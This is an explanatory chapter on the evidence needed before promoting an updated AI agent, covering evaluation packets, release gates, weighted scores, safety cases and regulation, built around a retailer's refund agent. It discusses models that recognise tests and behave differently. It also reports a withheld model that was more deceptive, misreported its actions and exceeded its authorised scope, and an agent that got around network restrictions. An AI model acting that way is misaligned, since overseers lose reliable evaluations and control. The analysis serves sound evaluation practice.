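Testing every candidate in a responsive environment can take a lot of resources. Wang and colleagues therefore propose PIVOT-KG, which reserves a limited number of detailed tests for the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. They measured regret, or how far the chosen option's real improvement fell short of the best available. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four detailed tests, average regret was 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly and 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG.

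PIVOT-KG helped clearly in Leduc poker but hardly at all in Kuhn poker. Its main result for the multi-agent games was inconclusive, and in one secondary comparison it did worse than spreading tests evenly. The method also relies on a statistical model fitted to earlier decisions, and all the evidence comes from simulations.

Small randomised comparisons are a weak test of improvement fidelity. When only 1% of customers talk to the candidate, word of its lax refunds may not spread, so the comparison mostly measures how it performs in the incumbent's environment. Keeping some customers on the incumbent after the full release doesn't solve this, because those customers are in the changed environment too. A better approach is to release the candidate across whole regions, compare them with similar regions that still use the incumbent, and check over several months whether the gain shrinks.

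### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may infer this from a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345, or from a scenario too neatly designed to provoke misconduct. If it then behaves differently, its results can misrepresent how it will behave in deployment, even on a held-out task that is new, uncontaminated and correctly marked.

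According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replay may reduce this problem because it uses real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in replayed conversations as in production, and much more often in traditional evaluations. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents that use tools, because a simulated tool, such as an order database, may contradict itself.

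The possible effect on a failure rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and fails in a share r of all of them. If it never fails when it recognises a test, its failure rate on the others is

r / (1 − a).

Suppose a model fails 1% of its tests but passes every one it recognises as a test. Its failure rate on the remaining tests is 1.25% if it recognises a fifth of them all, and 10% if it recognises nine tenths. The failure rate in deployment could be that high if the recognised and unrecognised tests are otherwise similar and the model rarely suspects a test in deployment.

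Test awareness can also distort the comparison between two policies. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both fail to request the order number in 4% of real refund conversations. The incumbent never detects a test, but the candidate detects half of them and always requests the number in those. The measured failure rate is then 4% for the incumbent and 2% for the candidate, so the update appears to halve the problem even though nothing changes for customers.

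These calculations describe what could happen, but a model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway, in which case its results are valid. A lower failure rate on recognised tests does not prove that awareness caused it, because the most obvious tests may also be the easiest. Measurements of awareness often depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they can miss cases where it recognises a test without writing that it has.

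Changing the cues while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. The retailer could run both policies on each refund task twice, once with "Test User" and order 12345, and once with a realistic name and number. If only the candidate asks for the order number less often in the realistic version, the team should distrust its gate score. If neither policy's behaviour changes, those cues probably don't matter, though the model could still be detecting the tests from other cues.

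## What evidence is sufficient to promote an update?

A team that promotes a candidate accepts that the system it tested is the one customers will get, that this system does better than the incumbent on the intended tasks, that it hasn't become unacceptably worse at anything important, and that the team can undo the change if these judgements turn out to be wrong. The retailer's p-value of 0.012 supports only the claim that the candidate is better on average. An evidence packet, the record used to decide on promotion, should contain support for each of these claims.

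*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update themselves, separates evidence that an update was useful from permission to use it more widely. For example, the retailer's agent might learn from one successful conversation that a customer with a broken kettle can get a refund without returning it. That may have been the right decision for a cheap kettle, but applying the same rule to televisions would be expensive.

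### What goes in the packet

| Entry | What it records | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and lineage | The exact weights, prompt, tools, code and test software, and what the candidate was built from | Releasing a different system from the one tested |
| Intended use and claimed improvement | The tasks and customers, and the gain that developers predicted before the test | Choosing a claim to fit the results |
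| Split and access log | What the gate set held out, and who has seen which results | Treating familiar data as unseen |
| Contamination results | The searches, the tasks removed and the likely misses | Mistaking recall for improvement |
| Paired effect | Wins, losses, a confidence interval and the planned test | Mistaking luck for improvement |
| Candidates tried | Every version scored on the gate set | Mistaking the luckiest version for the best |
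| Regressions by slice | Results on critical slices and must-pass cases | Missing a serious loss behind a better average |
| Failed and excluded runs | Crashes, timeouts and discarded attempts, with reasons | Improving a score by leaving out failures |
| Known gaps | Situations that the team didn't test | Assuming that untested behaviour is acceptable |
| Approver, monitoring and rollback | Who decides, what they will watch, and when and how they will restore the incumbent | Leaving a bad update in place |

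The entry for versions matters because small differences in software can change a result completely. Verma attaches a file called a run manifest to every saved model and every number he reports. It includes digital fingerprints of the evaluation script, the chat format and the tokenizer. One of his experiments was labeled as using a 4-bit number format that his hardware couldn't run, when it had actually used another format.

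In another case, he measured a method that speeds up a language model by having a small draft model propose tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The acceptance rate was about 28% at first, but 0.05% when he later ran the same models on newer serving software. He had not kept all the original settings, so he can't tell whether the new software caused the drop.

The packet also needs to record the version of each test. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) corrected the scores for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had configured the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who compares a later model's result on the new tests with Astra's result on the old ones may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

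Comparing the test results with a prediction made beforehand shows whether the developers understand their update. Yang proposes that an agent predict how each change will affect quality, cost and risk, and that an outside evaluator compare the prediction with the result. Large or repeated errors would lower confidence in the agent's later proposals. If the retailer's developers expected better answers about delivery but the whole gain came from answers about exchanges, the candidate may still be better, but they would have less reason to expect the gain to carry over to new products.

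The number of candidates compared can affect how much a winning score should be trusted. Jiang and colleagues trained four models with different settings to produce V5, the latest version of CARE, the customer-service system they built at Meituan. They scored all four on the same 559 cases and deployed the one with the highest combined score. The winner and the runner-up both passed 94.1% of the cases. Inspectors confirmed faults in 11 of the winner's conversations and 14 of the runner-up's, a difference that could easily be chance. V5's score is probably a little too high because it was the highest of four, and readers couldn't tell this from a packet that described only V5.

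Jiang and colleagues also record a candidate that never received a score. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred corrected replies, the model called tools continuously and failed a single-case check, so they stopped the test. They mark its result with a dash, which they explain means "unavailable, not zero". Without that entry, a later team might repeat the method or believe that every method in the study had produced a working agent.

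Known gaps in testing should determine what the team monitors after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company had released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. If the retailer has never tested conversations longer than 20 messages, its staff should read those conversations first.

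A rollback plan also has to cover what the candidate leaves behind. Suppose the candidate wrongly records in its customer notes that a customer is entitled to free returns. After a rollback, the incumbent will read that note. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that blocking a harmful action doesn't show that its cause has gone, because an agent may have copied the faulty information into other records. They found little research that tests whether such copies have been repaired. The retailer should practise a rollback that restores the notes as well as the agent.

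### Should every gate have to pass?

Once the packet is complete, the team still needs a rule for deciding whether to promote the candidate. The team could require the candidate to pass every gate, combine the results into a weighted total, or ask people to judge a written argument.

Yang's rule allows promotion only if the candidate improves held-out performance by a set amount, meets a safety threshold, keeps any increase in risk within a limit and gains no unapproved permissions. The candidate's record of origin must also be complete, and a rollback must be available. Yang has not implemented the rule. Verma's version comes from his own training runs, where the base model corresponds to the incumbent.

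| Gate | Threshold | If the candidate falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out result | Beats the base model by more than variation between training runs could explain | Don't promote |
| Sample size | At least 500 examples, and more for small gains | Test again |
| Same test | The base model ran with the same evaluation script | Block |
| Entropy | The model's uncertainty about the next token stays above a floor for that kind of model and task | Run further regression tests |
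| Reward variance | Attempts at the same task still earn different rewards | Block if the differences have collapsed |
| KL divergence | Distance from the reference model stays below a ceiling based on stable runs | Block if a gain coincides with a large distance |
| Output format | At most about 5% errors in format or tool calls | Block |

Verma sets the thresholds before a run and recommends that software apply them, so that a tired team can't talk itself into releasing a promising model. The table is a useful checklist for reinforcement learning, but it has no gate for particular slices such as refunds. Its minimum of 500 examples is also low for a mature agent. At the retailer's disagreement rate, a gain must be about 3.6 points or more for a paired test with 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

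The best argument for requiring a candidate to pass every gate is that strength on one requirement can't compensate for failure on another. Suppose a candidate falls short on refunds, and the refund gate passes such a candidate at most 5% of the time. Because the candidate must pass every gate, its chance of promotion is also at most 5%, however many gates there are and however closely their results are related. This protection depends on each gate requiring evidence of an acceptable result. A gate that passes a candidate unless it finds a significant loss doesn't provide it.

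Requiring a candidate to pass every gate can lead to rejecting a good one. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of seven independent gates, it has only about a 70% chance of passing them all. A gate can also measure something that doesn't matter by itself. In some of Verma's runs, entropy fell below its floor while held-out results continued to improve, so in his table low entropy leads to more tests rather than rejection.

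### When a gain can offset a loss

CARE uses a weighted score only for the offline part of the decision, giving equal weight to the share of simulated cases that pass and the share of conversations without a confirmed fault. A candidate that matches or beats the deployed version's score still needs an online comparison and a person's approval.

The step from V4 to V5 shows how a gain can offset a loss.

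| Version | Cases passed | Conversations with a fault | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 532 of 559 (95.17%) | 23 of 559 (4.11%) | 95.53 |
| V5 | 526 of 559 (94.10%) | 11 of 559 (1.97%) | 96.07 |

V5 passed six fewer cases but had 12 fewer faulty conversations. A rule that allowed neither measurement to get worse would have rejected it. Jiang and colleagues chose the combined score because it allows this kind of trade-off.

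The best argument for a weighted total is that almost every update makes something slightly worse, so a rule that forbids all losses will keep an inferior agent in use. To set the weights, the team must state how much of one thing it would give up for another. Teams that use separate gates make such choices too, but they may not notice because the choices are built into the thresholds.

CARE's combined score protected against one very bad trade of accuracy for fewer faults. The model that handed almost every customer to a person had few faults, but it passed so few cases that it scored only 56.61. V5's fault rate is 1.97%, so even a successor with no faults could lose at most 1.97 points of accuracy without lowering the score.

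But the total counts every failed case equally, so it would be the same if V5's six lost cases all involved payments. In the live comparison, V5's customers were 3.29 points less satisfied than GPT-5.4's with refunds and compensation, although V5's overall satisfaction was slightly higher. Jiang and colleagues warn that few customers rated each type of conversation, so this gap is only a reason to look more closely.

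The rule also doesn't account for chance. V4 had replaced V3 with a lead of 0.11, but one case passing or failing changes the combined score by 0.09. A team that uses a combined score should calculate a confidence interval for the difference, as it would for any other score.

The retailer's average pass rate weights every conversation equally. The candidate has 32 net wins outside refunds and 8 net losses on refunds, so it comes out ahead as long as a failed refund counts for less than four other failures. Some people at the retailer may think a failed refund should count for more, but they should have agreed on the weight before the test, because afterwards everyone knows which weights would get the candidate promoted.

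### What a reasoned case can add

A team can satisfy either kind of rule without having run the right tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, in which developers argue step by step, and in a form that can withstand challenge, that a system's risks are acceptable for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In its safety case, the retailer might argue that the candidate won't overpay refunds because it passed the refund tests and the payment system blocks duplicates. A reviewer could then ask what happens if a customer has two accounts.

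The best argument for a reasoned case is that it can include evidence nobody expected when they wrote the gates, and that the team has to explain why each result matters. No gate covered the expert testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but reviewers could have treated it as a reason to investigate.

They could also dismiss it, as OpenAI did. People who want to release the candidate may make a persuasive case for it, and the length of that case can make a weak argument harder to see. Using human judgement to stop a candidate therefore seems safer than using it to excuse a failed gate. Reviewers should be free to reject a candidate that has passed every gate. If they think a gate is wrong, they should change it for the next test and record why.

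The three rules work well together. Absolute gates are suited for severe harms and for preset limits on important losses. Within those limits, a weighted total can settle ordinary trade-offs, and reviewers can judge whether the tests support the claim. Combining the rules is more complicated than using any one alone, but it lets a clumsier greeting count against a candidate without treating it as seriously as disclosing someone's address.

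### Why OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's explanation in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. Jain also said that anything involving safety and alignment requires a trade-off.

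Later articles summarising the *Journal*'s report say that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that, in tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* didn't name. Outsiders therefore can't judge how large the regressions were or whether chance could explain them.

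According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the candidate also completed complex tasks better and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The gain and the loss may have the same cause, since an agent that gives up less easily may also push past a limit where it should have stopped. A total score weighted mostly towards completed tasks could have favoured releasing the candidate.

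OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If this was one of the two evaluations on which the newer model did worse than GPT-6 Astra, a single failure would have been enough to make its measured rate worse.

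GPT-6 Astra did not always stay in scope, despite its perfect score on that evaluation. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, it was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. Two tests of roughly the same behaviour thus ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, so a packet should name the exact test instead of reporting that a model "passed the scope evaluation".

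Some articles discuss the decision alongside an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI said the agent was a different model, so the incident isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have made the company more cautious.

OpenAI kept the incumbent in use and planned to investigate what caused the regression while it continued to refine the underlying model. On 29 September, the company added a section about new always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra to that model's system card, its published safety report.

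### How regulators treat updates

A team that writes its own gates can also change them. Outside rules make this harder, but they differ in what they require of developers and in who checks compliance.

A medical device maker can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise certain future changes along with the device. The application includes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what risks they create. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. Under the ordinary rules, a change outside the plan requires a new review if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

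The FDA checks the plan in advance, and the maker tests each update. This works for an image classifier that a company regularly retrains on new scans, because the tests and limits can stay the same, but it works less well for an open-ended agent, because a plan can't set limits for abilities that nobody has foreseen.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models subject to these duties and those under California's frontier AI law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

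Whether an update is material depends on its effect rather than on which part of the system changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase its risk. For its most capable models, OpenAI also reviews at least every six months whether the report needs updating. Connecting an unchanged model to a payment system could therefore require a revision, while retraining a model without changing its capabilities might not.

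Both arrangements mainly concern marketed products, but an agent can cause harm during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could do damage without a malicious user, so its safeguards have to cover internal development as well as release. The developer then has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient before training starts, rather than before promotion. OpenAI chose to delay the run, which gives outsiders less assurance than a duty that a regulator can enforce.

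The retailer can borrow from both arrangements, even though its agent is neither a medical device nor a frontier model. It can set its tests and limits before each monthly update, as in an FDA plan, and start a new review whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission, as in the EU.

### The retailer's decision

The retailer's packet fits on one page.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Versions and lineage | The candidate is the incumbent with weights fine-tuned on customer ratings. The prompt, tools and code are the same. The packet lists fingerprints of both agents and the test software. |
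| Intended use and claimed improvement | Customer-service conversations in the retailer's current markets. The developers predicted a higher average pass rate. |
| Split and access log | One task per customer, from customers held out of the training data. The developers have seen no gate tasks or scores. |
| Contamination | A lineage search found that 60 of 1,060 tasks had leaked. The keeper removed all 60 for both agents. |
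| Paired effect | 64 wins and 40 losses on 1,000 tasks. The pass rate rose from 70.0% to 72.4%, a gain of 2.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 4.4). The planned sign test gave p = 0.012 against a limit of 0.05. **Pass** |
| Candidates tried | One, on a gate set that the team had not used before. |
| Regressions by slice | Refund passes fell from 48 to 40 out of 50, a loss of 16 points. The preset rule required evidence that any loss was smaller than 5 points. **Fail** |
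| Failed and excluded runs | Seven tasks hit database timeouts, and the keeper reran them for both agents. The only exclusions were the 60 leaked tasks. |
| Known gaps | Conversations in Welsh, conversations longer than 20 messages, and fraud that adapts to the new agent. The lineage search may have missed some leaks. |
| Approver, monitoring and rollback | The head of customer service, who did not work on the update. A release would have started with 1% of customers and daily checks on refunds, with the incumbent ready to take over. |
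| Decision | **Keep the incumbent** |

The average gain is probably real, but it isn't enough to decide on promotion because the team also set a limit of 5 points on any loss in refund tasks. With only 50 refund tasks, even a candidate as good as the current policy could fail that gate for lack of evidence. But a 90% interval for this candidate's loss runs from about 6 to 26 points, so the loss probably does exceed the limit.

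Planning such a small slice was still a mistake. If two equally good agents disagree on 10% of refund tasks, the team needs about 250 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below 5 percentage points. It should write at least that many tasks before it tests another candidate, or it may reject a good one.

Someone will probably suggest using the candidate for everything except refunds, which is reasonable, but the team should test the complete combination on new tasks. It would have gained 3.2 points on the gate tasks, more than the candidate alone, but the team thought of it after seeing those results. The combination is also a new policy, and it needs software that recognises a refund request, including one that appears halfway through a conversation about a late parcel.

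The developers could instead look for the cause of the refund failures. Since customers liked quick refunds, the ratings may have taught the agent to skip the order number. They can check this on the development set and change the training feedback. They now know that the candidate failed on refunds, so the next gate set needs new refund tasks. The next test also needs its own share of the allowed error, which they should have set aside before testing the first candidate.

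### Less evidence for a greeting, more for a payment

The retailer doesn't need a packet of this size for every change. Suppose it wants to shorten the agent's greeting, and also to let the agent pay refunds of up to £1,000 without staff approval.

| | Shorter greeting | Refunds without staff approval |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cost of a mistake | Some customers find the agent abrupt | The retailer pays money it may not recover |
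| Test of the average effect | A small comparison on the development set | A gate test, then a live comparison |
| Tests of critical behaviour | The existing must-pass cases | Thousands of varied refund trials, including attempted fraud |
| Reviewer | A colleague of the developer | Someone independent, with the power to refuse |
| First release | All customers, with close monitoring | A few customers, with staff still approving each payment |
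| Effect of a rollback | Restores the old greeting within minutes | Stops further payments but doesn't recover earlier ones |

For the greeting, a false promotion and a wrongful rejection both do little harm. If the harms are equal, then under the earlier rule the team should promote the change whenever it is more likely than not to help. The team can save the gate set for a decision that matters more. It should still run the must-pass cases, because a change to the prompt can affect much more than the greeting.

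The refund change needs more evidence even if the weights and prompt stay the same. It gives the agent a new permission, so under Yang's rule somebody outside the agent has to approve it. Suppose the agent would handle 500 large refunds a month, and each wrong payment would cost the retailer £1,000. After 300 trials without a wrong payment, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%, so errors could cost about £5,000 a month. After 3,000 trials without a wrong payment, the limit is about 0.1%, or £500 a month.

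Those limits apply only to customers like the ones in the trials, and fraudsters will look for cases that the retailer left out. The payment system should cap the daily total of refunds and refuse a second refund for the same order, whatever the agent requests. During the first weeks, staff can continue to approve each payment while the team records how often they overrule the agent. If they overrule it often, the retailer can keep the approval step, though customers with large refunds will wait a little longer.
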